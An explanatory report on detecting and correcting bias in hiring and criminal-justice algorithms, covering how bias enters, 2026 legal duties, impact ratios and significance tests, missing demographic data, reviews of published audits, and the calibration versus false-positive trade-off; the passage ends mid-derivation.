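# Finding and correcting bias in hiring and criminal justice algorithms: audits, technical fixes and human review

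## What these tools do and how bias gets into them

Employers use software to rank job applicants, and courts use it to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Decision tools like these score, rank or classify people using patterns fitted to past data, and they either inform a decision about those people or make it. A tool is biased when it puts members of a group at an unjustified disadvantage. After about a decade of work, researchers, regulators and the tools' makers still disagree about how to find this bias and what to do about it.

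Much of the vocabulary for bias comes from discrimination law. A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of their group, as when a manager rejects every application from a woman. Disparate impact means applying a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, such as a minimum height requirement, which excludes more women than men. Few vendors feed race or sex into their tools, so most complaints about decision tools concern disparate impact. A gap between groups is not enough to decide such a case, because an employer may defend the practice as job-related and necessary to the business. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows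 (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job-discrimination law, gives this test for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

### A CV ranker and a pretrial risk score

A company that advertises a customer-service job might receive 1,000 CVs. Its CV ranker uses the text of each CV and the job description to score the CV from 0 to 100, then sorts the CVs by score. Recruiters read the top 200 and invite some of those applicants to interview. The other 800 get a rejection email, probably without anyone having read their CVs. Older rankers count features such as years of experience or matching keywords and weight them by how past applicants fared. Newer ones pass the CV and job description to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with written instructions to rate the match.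 The employer then gets a score and perhaps a paragraph of reasons, but no table of weights to inspect.

Ranking applicants is one of several stages in hiring. In *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2019) describe a funnel that runs from finding candidates through screening and interviewing to selection, with software used at every stage. They cite an estimate that 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, though such a system may do little more than store and sort applications. The three products they examined, all available in the UK, worked differently. Pymetrics had applicants play short games, derived scores for traits such as "delayed gratification", and compared each profile with those of top performers in the same role. HireVue scored video interviews and games and sent the best matches to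 a human interviewer. Applied left the scoring to people and helped them look for bias in it.

The pretrial risk score belongs to an older tradition. After an arrest, a court officer looks up the defendant's record and fills in a form with their age, current charge, pending cases, past convictions and missed hearings. The tool turns the answers into points and the points into a risk level. At the first hearing, the judge reads the level and decides whether to release the defendant (and on what conditions), set bail or order detention. The judge also sees things that no form records. Some are informative, such as a gang tattoo or a show of remorse, and others, such as the defendant's demeanour, are close to noise.

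Many court tools are simpler than the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on them and found that most use classical statistics. They could identify only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's Board of Probation and Parole. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent US pretrial tool, uses nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome, and then rounded those multipliers to whole numbers. Suppose a missed hearing in the past two years multiplies the odds of another by 2.1, and a pending charge multiplies them by 1.3. Rounding gives two points and one point, so a defendant with both gets three. An officer can do the sum on paper. Equivant, the vendor of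 a commercial rival called COMPAS, publishes little about how its tool works, but outside researchers' reconstructions suggest that it too comes close to a weighted sum.

A points table is easier to inspect than a language model because anyone can see which answer produced which points. But the table can still be unfair, since its weights come from records that may be biased.

### Four routes by which bias enters

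A model's label is the outcome developers train it to predict, and it is nearly always a stand-in for what the user wants to know. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit an offence, but the data contain arrests. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods, 20 of every 100 released defendants commit a new offence. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 10 of the 20, but they arrest only 5 in the second. The recorded rearrest rates are then 10% and 5%, and any model that fits the records well will rate defendants from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. Testing the model against the same records will not expose the mistake, because the records contain it too. Hiring labels such as "was hired" and "top performer" have a similar weakness. They record what managers thought of people, so a tool trained on them reproduces the managers' preferences along with any accurate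 judgements of skill. The best-known case is Amazon's abandoned CV tool, which was trained on a decade of mostly male applications.

The second way bias gets in is through proxies, which are features that carry information about group membership without naming it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that risk instruments leave out race but typically include age, and black defendants in US data tend to be younger than white ones. A ZIP code can carry similar information, as can the wording of a CV. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues cite research showing that the language candidates use is a proxy for social class and affects their chances of an interview. A language model processes all of a CV's wording, so deleting the applicant's name still leaves many cues, such as a women's college or a sports club.

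Leaving out the protected characteristic can also cause harm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a tool that treats convicted women like convicted men may overestimate the women's likelihood of reoffending. Letting the tool take sex into account would address this error, but doing so is awkward under laws that forbid treating people differently because of their sex.

A third source of bias is data in which some groups barely appear. Burrows warns that hiring tools built on data that do not adequately represent all workers can exclude qualified people on the basis of race, sex, ethnicity or disability. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues cite evidence that the speech and face recognition used in automated interviews performs poorly, particularly for women of colour. If the software transcribes an applicant's answer wrongly, she loses credit for words she said. Court tools have a similar problem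 when a county adopts a scoring table fitted to defendants elsewhere, and evidence on how well particular tools work in new settings is limited.

The last way bias gets in is through how people use a model's output. A risk model produces a probability, and someone has to decide where "high risk" begins. Imagine 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, scored from 1 to 6. If the court flags everyone at 5 or above, it flags 100 people in one group and 120 in the other. If it lowers the threshold to 4, it flags 200 and 350. The scores are the same, but the gap between the groups has grown from 2 percentage points to 15. The right threshold depends on how many needless detentions a court will accept to prevent one missed hearing or new offence, and statistics cannot settle that. The employer with 1,000 CVs makes the same sort of choice, usually with less thought, when it decides that recruiters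 will read 200. Users can also add bias by following a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. The person who was supposed to catch an error in the ranking may then miss it.

How the bias got in matters, because a fix for one source may do nothing for another. Adding recordings of under-represented speakers should improve the transcriber, but adding arrest records from the heavily patrolled neighbourhood would only reinforce the model's error.

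### Who checks, and what they can see

Checking a tool involves several parties, and each holds different evidence. The vendor has the model and the training data. The employer or court has the applicants or defendants, sets the cut-off, and later learns what happened to some of those people. An outside auditor has whatever those two hand over, which may be little. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues had no access to client data or trained models, so they worked from white papers, patents, marketing material and, for one product, source code. A regulator can demand documents where a statute gives it the power. Pymetrics tested its scores for group differences on data from several customers, but a clean result does not show how the tool treats any one customer's applicants.

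Auditors of a CV ranker usually start with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. For risk scores, the usual measures concern errors. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the tool had flagged as high risk. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same observed outcome rate in every group. For example, if one in ten white defendants with a certain score is later rearrested, so is one in ten black defendants with that score. A tool can pass one of these tests and fail another, which was the central issue in the long dispute over COMPAS.

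Human review can mean two different jobs. In a pre-launch review, people examine evidence on the whole tool, including rates across thousands of cases, and decide whether to approve it, send it back or reject it. In a case review, a person checks the tool's output on one individual and overrides it if necessary. A recruiter who opens a low-ranked CV may notice that the tool marked the applicant down for a two-year gap spent caring for a parent, which no table of selection rates would show. But the recruiter cannot tell from that CV whether the tool rejects women twice as often as men. An organisation that has a person review every decision may therefore never have checked for patterns across those decisions, and the law does not always require it to.

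### Legal duties as of December 2026

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool.

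The European Union's AI Act goes further, but its main duties for these tools do not apply yet. Article 10 requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to use training and test data of adequate quality and to look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 14 requires them to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 explicitly requires providers to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The deployer, the employer or authority using the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this division of duties fits the problem, because over-reliance arises where the deployer uses the system, while the duty to enable awareness falls on the provider. They also note that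 the Act gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is unacceptable, so it has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for one category of high-risk systems. The National Law Review confirms that this category includes employment and law enforcement uses. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, so an employer could keep using an old CV ranker for years without the duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The amendment also now allows deployers, as well as providers, to process sensitive data that auditors need, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct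 bias and under safeguards.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before that law took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises the new act, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. From 1 January 2027, developers must give deployers documentation that covers training data, known limitations and instructions for human review. Deployers must tell people when they use a covered tool, explain its role within 30 days of an adverse decision, and offer meaningful human review and reconsideration on request. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the legislature dropped the earlier law's duty of care and annual impact assessments. Rejected applicants will have a right to human review of their own cases, but the act does not require employers to assess the whole tool each year. The Colorado General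 Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also exempts tools used solely to summarise or organise information for certain kinds of human review. Employers whose software summarises CVs without scoring them may try to rely on this exemption.

California and Illinois regulate these tools mainly through existing discrimination law. California's Civil Rights Council adopted regulations, effective 1 October 2025, that apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated systems and require employers to keep related records for four years. Separate California privacy rules, as adopted in 2025, require businesses to give notice when they use automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using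 ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. It also requires them to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions.

Federal agencies have been withdrawing support for disparate-impact liability, although Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, still provides for it and only Congress or the courts can remove it. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's rules are unconstitutional where they allow liability for disparate effects alone, without regard to the employer's likely intent, according to HR Law Watch's *disparate impact theory faces further federal scrutiny* (2026). SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that in December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding its decades-old guidelines on employee selection. The vote was 2–1 on 8 December, and the rescission includes the four-fifths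 rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The EEOC had projected an effective date in January 2027 and, in a summary quoted by the National Law Review, said the step would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Also on 8 December, the commissioners voted to end large companies' annual reports on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers, which the agency had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Employers can still calculate an impact ratio, and workers can still sue over a low one, but the EEOC will no longer offer 0.8 as a benchmark.

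Defendants have less legal protection because none of the city and state measures above covers pretrial risk scores. Most concern employment, and Colorado's list of consequential decisions leaves out criminal justice. The closest federal counterpart was Title VI of the same 1964 act, which applies to recipients of federal funds, including many courts and pretrial agencies. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What’s Next?*, the Justice Department has removed the ban on disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, although evidence of unequal effects can still help prove intentional discrimination.

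## Measuring whether a hiring tool treats groups differently

The simplest bias check on a hiring tool is to compare how often it advances applicants from different groups. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, but deciding which applications to count and finding out which group each applicant belongs to take much longer.

### Choosing the stage, the job, the cut-off and the employer

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), a study of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, shows how much an audit's result can depend on the stage of hiring and the kind of job. The agency's analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue for candidates and send each employer a shortlist. The study analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. That difference is small enough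 to be chance, so an auditor who compared only those two figures would have found nothing wrong.

The gaps were in the shortlists, where analysts selected 11.87% of men and 9.00% of women for full-time jobs, making the women's rate 76% of the men's. For part-time jobs, women did slightly better than men. In jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, the women's rate was 79% of the men's, while there was no gap in lower-paid jobs. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force, and comparing rates cannot reveal such an absence. Galdón-Clavell could not say what caused the gaps because the dataset left out candidates' qualifications and TalentClue keeps its matching rules secret.

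Moving the cut-off can widen or narrow the gap between groups, as it did with the defendants' risk scores. An auditor should therefore use the score below which the employer stops reading applications, which varies between customers of the same vendor.

The choice of employer causes the most trouble, because vendors often test their tools on applicants to many employers at once, which can hide a disparity at one of them. Suppose a vendor has ten customers, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool advances 50 men and 50 women. At the tenth, it advances 50 men and 30 women, so women there advance at 60% of the men's rate. In the pooled data, the tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women, so the women's rate is 96% of the men's.

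Something similar happened at Pymetrics, the vendor of game-based tests that had checked its scores on several customers' data together. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers for *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Across all positions, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, which would comfortably pass the four-fifths rule.

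Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data to test for Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact, meaning the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance. Those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and these received about 15% of Asian applicants' applications. If the tool had recommended people for those positions at the rate of the most favoured group, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward. The adverse impact occurred even though Pymetrics aims to remove bias from every model it builds, and grouping the positions by broad occupation hid nearly all of it. US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues argue that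 the pooled figure was at best an incomplete application of the rule.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

After settling the scope, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. Employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so auditors of hiring tools can seldom calculate false positive rates or calibration, which are central to the arguments over court risk scores.

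New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an invented example in which a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). Dividing each selection rate by the higher one gives impact ratios of 1.00 for men and 0.98 for women. The tool also advances 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%, the highest rate of any racial group) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84.

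Both 0.98 and 0.84 satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the rule is losing its official backing in the US. The EEOC has voted to rescind the guidelines that contain it, and the Office of Personnel Management, which writes hiring rules for federal agencies, has removed references to those guidelines from its regulations. The Office's change took effect on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. New York employers must keep publishing impact ratios because DCWP, which modelled its calculation on the federal guidelines, wrote the formula into the city's own rules.

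### Why the ratio needs a significance test

Chance alone will produce some gap between any two groups, and in small groups the gap can be large. Bommasani and colleagues checked for this with a standard z-test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would produce if the tool treated both groups alike:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

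Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are their numbers of applicants, and $p$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant when $z$ is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

If a small employer's tool advances 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women, the impact ratio is 0.70, well below the threshold. But $p$ is 17/40, the denominator is 0.156, and the gap of 0.15 gives a z of about 1. Advancing three more women would have closed the gap. If a very large employer advances 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.96, yet z is about 2.8, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The table adds two comparisons from DCWP's invented example, with z calculated by the same formula.

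| Comparison | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 men, 7 of 20 women | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 men, 4,800 of 10,000 women | 0.96 | 2.8 |
| 412 of 797 white applicants, 170 of 390 Black applicants | 0.84 | 2.6 |
| 215 of 412 white men, 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women | 0.79 | 0.9 |

An auditor using only the four-fifths rule would flag the result for Native American women and pass the one for Black applicants. But advancing one more Native American woman would raise that group's ratio from 0.79 to 0.90, while the tool would have had to advance about 32 more Black applicants to match the white rate. The rule for Local Law 144 requires the ratios but not a significance test.

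The z-test has the opposite weakness. It will flag gaps too small to matter if the pool is large enough, and it will miss serious bias in a small pool. If 20 men and 20 women apply and 10 men advance, z reaches 1.96 only when 4 or fewer women advance. A z of 1 at a small employer therefore doesn't settle whether the tool is biased. Adding several years of applications for the same job would help. Adding other employers' applications would also enlarge the pool, but it would hide the differences the auditor is looking for.

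An auditor who tests hundreds of jobs will also get some false alarms. In the Pymetrics data, 17.6% of the positions tested for Black applicants fell below 0.8 with a z of at least 1.96. That share dropped to 10.6% after Bommasani and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold for significance so that no more than about 5% of the flagged positions should be false alarms. They note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much to a regulator choosing which employers to investigate.

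### How New York's rule adapts the calculation

Local Law 144 covers tools that score applicants as well as tools that select them, but scores alone don't give a selection rate. DCWP therefore defined a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio for these tools is a group's scoring rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate.

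The median is a poor guide when the employer reads only the top of the list. Suppose the employer with 1,000 CVs, whose recruiters read 200, has 500 male and 500 female applicants. If 250 of each score above the median, both scoring rates are 50% and the ratio is 1.00. But the top 200 might contain 130 men and 70 women, giving selection rates of 26% and 14% and a ratio of 0.54. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* that the median test misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores, as did the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft of the rule. They found that both measures could underestimate bias in real recruitment data and in constructed examples.

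Auditors must calculate the ratios by sex, by race and for each combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The combinations matter because a tool could advance women and Black applicants at acceptable rates overall and still reject Black women unusually often. The categories come from the EEO-1, the federal workforce report that the EEOC has voted to end. The EEOC's original proposal (2026) also covered five related forms.

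The requirements for the audit's data are looser. An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' applicants if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. DCWP's example merges data from several employers into one set of ratios, which Bommasani and colleagues criticise for blurring the differences between jobs and even between companies. If there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", which the rule defines only as data that did not come from using the tool on real candidates. The applicants need not be New Yorkers, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) reports that the population breakdowns in some published audits did not resemble New York's.

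The rule also lets auditors leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In DCWP's example, that would omit the ratio for Native American and Alaska Native applicants, who number 41 out of 2,584. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* objects that the groups left out are often the most vulnerable to bias. The exclusion is statistically reasonable, though, because a ratio based on 41 people changes a good deal when one person's result changes. The auditor must still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

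### When applicants do not give their sex or race

All these calculations leave out people whose group the auditor does not know. The only thing Local Law 144 requires the auditor to publish about them is how many there are. About 60% of applicants in the Pymetrics data had no recorded race, and 24% of the Barcelona records lacked gender.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far such gaps could move a published ratio. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 40 applicants gave no sex. The published impact ratio for women is 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. Now assume that all 40 were women. If the tool rejected every one of them, the women's selection rate would be 45/140, or 32%. If it advanced every one, the rate would be 85/140, or 61%. In general, for a group with $a$ known applicants, $s$ of them advanced, and $x$ people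 of unknown group, the selection rate must lie in this range:

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

Dividing both ends of the range for the women's selection rate by the men's rate, held fixed at 50%, gives an impact ratio for women of 0.64 to 1.21. The published ratio of 0.90 is therefore compatible both with a tool that clearly fails the four-fifths rule and with one that favours women.

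The 40 unknown applicants are unlikely to have all been women. A milder assumption is that they divide like the known applicants, into 20 women and 20 men. The women's rate then lies between 45/120 and 65/120, and the ratio lies between 0.75 and 1.08 if the men's rate stays at 50%. But if the tool had advanced all 20 unknown men and rejected all 20 unknown women, the ratio would drop back to 0.64.

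Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors could narrow these ranges by reporting how the tool treated the people who left the question blank. Suppose it advanced 19 of the 40. If all 40 were women, the women's rate would be 64/140, and the ratio would be 0.91 rather than a range. But in the worst case, the 19 were all men and the 21 whom the tool rejected were all women, which would make the ratio 0.64 again. Auditors would need better group data to rule out that case.

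Missing demographic data affects the ratios of small groups most. An example from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) includes 390 known Black applicants but leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the impact ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, depending on how many of the 250 were selected.

### Asking applicants or guessing

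An auditor can fill gaps in demographic data by asking applicants or by guessing. Asking is more accurate, but people can decline, and those who fear discrimination may be the most likely to. Some applicants are never asked. Pymetrics, for example, could collect demographic data only if the employer allowed it.

Guesses about an applicant's gender or race usually start from the name. Software compares a first name with records of how many men and women have it, or a surname with census data on race. In the US, analysts often add the address, because the racial make-up of a neighbourhood changes the probabilities. The software will probably classify a Black applicant with a common surname who lives in a mostly white suburb as white. Auditors and researchers often combine self-reported data with guesses. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), a study of the Danish job portal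 Jobindex, used self-reported gender for about 41% of CVs, inferred it for about 36% and had none for the rest.

Random errors in guessing people's sex shrink the measured gap, because each group then contains some members of the other. For example, if a hiring tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, the true ratio of their selection rates is 0.70. If the software that guesses sex is wrong about one person in five, the group labeled men contains 800 men and 200 women, of whom the tool advances 470. The group labeled women contains 800 women and 200 men, of whom it advances 380. The measured ratio is 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

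Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited developers and providers of recruitment tools, all of whom had agreed to take part. It did not examine tools that use generative AI. The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that many providers tested for bias, often with the four-fifths rule as a minimum. Most of these providers could show what they had changed as a result, which was typically to remove a feature that was causing a gap or reduce its weight. Others ran no such test and relied on removing demographic information and proxies from the input.

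Several providers had guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from the name alone. They could infer only broad ethnic categories such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and could not infer characteristics such as disability. The providers generally could not show that their guesses were accurate enough to detect bias, and very few had properly assessed the risk of missing it. The ICO concluded that inferred data is not accurate enough for bias monitoring and so does not comply with data protection law.

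Guessing applicants' ethnicity also raised a privacy problem. UK law gives special protection to data about ethnicity, and the ICO applies that protection whether the applicant stated their ethnicity or the provider guessed it. Providers did not always treat their guesses as protected data or have a lawful basis for making them, and applicants often did not know the guesses existed. One company let recruiters use its guesses to filter candidates in or out by gender or ethnicity. For bias testing, that company relied on an outside firm that used only artificial data.

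The ICO would prefer companies to send applicants an optional survey after the recruitment process. It praised one maker of game-based tests that gave a similar survey straight after the games and repeated its checks on the people who had not answered. It also considered the diversity forms that many employers collect from new recruits. These would be more accurate than guesses, but reusing them for this purpose would probably break the rule against repurposing personal data. They would also be of little use for calculating an impact ratio because they leave out rejected applicants. The companies accepted 97% of the ICO's 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part.

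A voluntary survey will never reach everyone, so an auditor who follows this advice still has to publish a range alongside the ratio.

### What 116 New York audits established

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union and several universities, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, as an employer's report can contain a separate audit for each tool and job. The reports covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

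In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This share is high partly because an audit covering every required category contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for the combinations. An earlier study of 13 reports, cited by Gerchick and colleagues, found that 96% of individual ratios were above 0.8. If the other 4% were scattered at random, about 60% of full audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues found that in 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group was selected at less than four-fifths of a white group's rate. The rest followed no clear pattern, and small groups probably explain some of them.

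Auditors did not all use the same formula. The ratio should divide each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, so it should never exceed 1, yet 54% of audits contained at least one ratio that did. Most of those were DCI Consulting Group's audits of tools from HireVue, a video-interview vendor. DCI's way of combining data sometimes put a different group's rate in the denominator. The analysis excluded two tools from another vendor, HackerRank, including a plagiarism detector, because being "selected" by them was the worse result.

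Group data was missing for at least some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several the people of unknown race or sex far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues applied their bounds wherever an audit disclosed how many people lacked group data. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If they were split between groups in the same proportions as the known applicants, 28% could be. Gerchick and colleagues concede that the first assumption is unlikely to hold, but they read research on how employers collect demographic data as suggesting that the second is unlikely too. The two percentages show how many of the published ratios are too uncertain to determine whether a tool breaks the four-fifths rule, not how many tools break it.

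The origin of the data was often a bigger problem than the gaps in it. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and for 9% Gerchick and colleagues could not tell. In at least one case, the "test data" consisted of scores from a random-number generator. Such scores favour no group, and an audit based on them does not measure the tool. Another set of test data gave every group the same selection rate.

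Reports based on real applicants were also hard to interpret. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue tools, and some of the results were identical, most likely because they drew on the same analysis. The law allows that, but a reader of Pfizer's report cannot tell how many of the applicants had applied to Pfizer. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of audits. They could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with a follow-up report from 2024, and some of the follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the same period.

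At best, these audits could show that, among applicants who gave their race and sex, at a certain group of employers over a certain period, the tool advanced each group at the published rate. Vendors and auditors claimed much more. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group or say whether any group data was missing. Another audit, which used only test data, came with a dashboard that marked every result green, for "clear". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" when group data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

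Even a complete audit under Local Law 144 would cover only race and sex, not age or disability, and would not test whether the tool measures anything the job requires. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make auditors publish uncertainty ranges, use the cut-offs that employers set and follow common guidelines before they announce a verdict. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has met its duty and may keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

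## Measuring errors in risk scores used by courts

An auditor can check how often a court's risk score flags people from each group as high risk, but a gap between those rates is hard to interpret. If a tool flags 75% of one group and 25% of another, it may be treating the first group unfairly, or more people in that group may go on to miss hearings or commit offences. Equal rates can also mislead, because a tool could flag a quarter of each group while picking out the right people in one and choosing almost at random in the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, accepts equal rates as a goal for employment and admissions but finds them hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

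Courts can find out what released defendants went on to do, so auditors can compare the predictions with the outcomes and count the mistakes. Employers usually lack this kind of evidence.

### Calibration, false positives and false negatives

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 released defendants. Within two years, police rearrest 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second. These shares, 50% and 30%, are the groups' base rates. The tool rates each defendant as high or low risk. In both groups, police rearrest 60% of the people rated high and 20% of those rated low.

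This tool is therefore calibrated. In symbols, if $Y=1$ stands for a rearrest, $S$ for the score and $R$ for the group, calibration requires that for every score $s$:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, R=1) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, R=2)$$

These rates determine how many people the tool rates high. If it rates $h$ people high in the first group, then $0.6h + 0.2(1000-h) = 500$, so $h$ is 750. In the second group, the right-hand side is 300, so $h$ is 250.

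| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high, rearrested | 450 | 150 |
| Rated high, not rearrested | 300 | 100 |
| Rated low, rearrested | 50 | 150 |
| Rated low, not rearrested | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 300/500 = 60% | 100/700 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 50/500 = 10% | 150/300 = 50% |

The false negative rate is the share of rearrested people whom the tool rated low. Given the two groups' false positive rates, a judge who detained everyone rated high would jail 60% of the people in the first group who would not have been rearrested, compared with 14% in the second group.

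A defender of the tool could answer, also correctly, that 40% of high ratings are wrong in each group. The defender divides the first group's 300 mistaken flags by the 750 people flagged, while the critic divides them by the 500 people who were not rearrested.

### Why a tool cannot pass every test

Chouldechova showed that these quantities are tied together. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome, 60% in the example. A tool has predictive parity when this value is the same in every group. With $p$ for the base rate, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates:

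$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR)$$

For the first group, this gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%. For the second, it gives 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5, or 14%. Predictive parity makes the middle term the same for both groups, but the first term differs because the base rates differ. The groups can therefore have equal false positive rates only if their false negative rates differ, or if the tool's flags are never wrong.

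An auditor who tries to correct the tool in this example will run into this limit. To cut the first group's false positive rate to 14% while keeping the predictive value at 60%, the tool would have to miss 79% of the people later rearrested, up from 10%. If it instead matched both of the second group's error rates, it would flag 321 people in the first group, and police would rearrest 78% of them, compared with 60% of those flagged in the second. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat a flag more seriously for someone in the first group.

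*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. It set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 60% of the people who score 0.6 have the outcome. The average score among people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average among people who do not. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

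The example's numbers are enough to show why. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people rearrested (in the first group, 750 × 0.6 + 250 × 0.2 = 500). Let $x$ be the average score of people with no rearrest and $y$ the average score of people with one. If both averages are the same in the two groups, then:

$$500x + 500y = 500$$
$$700x + 300y = 300$$

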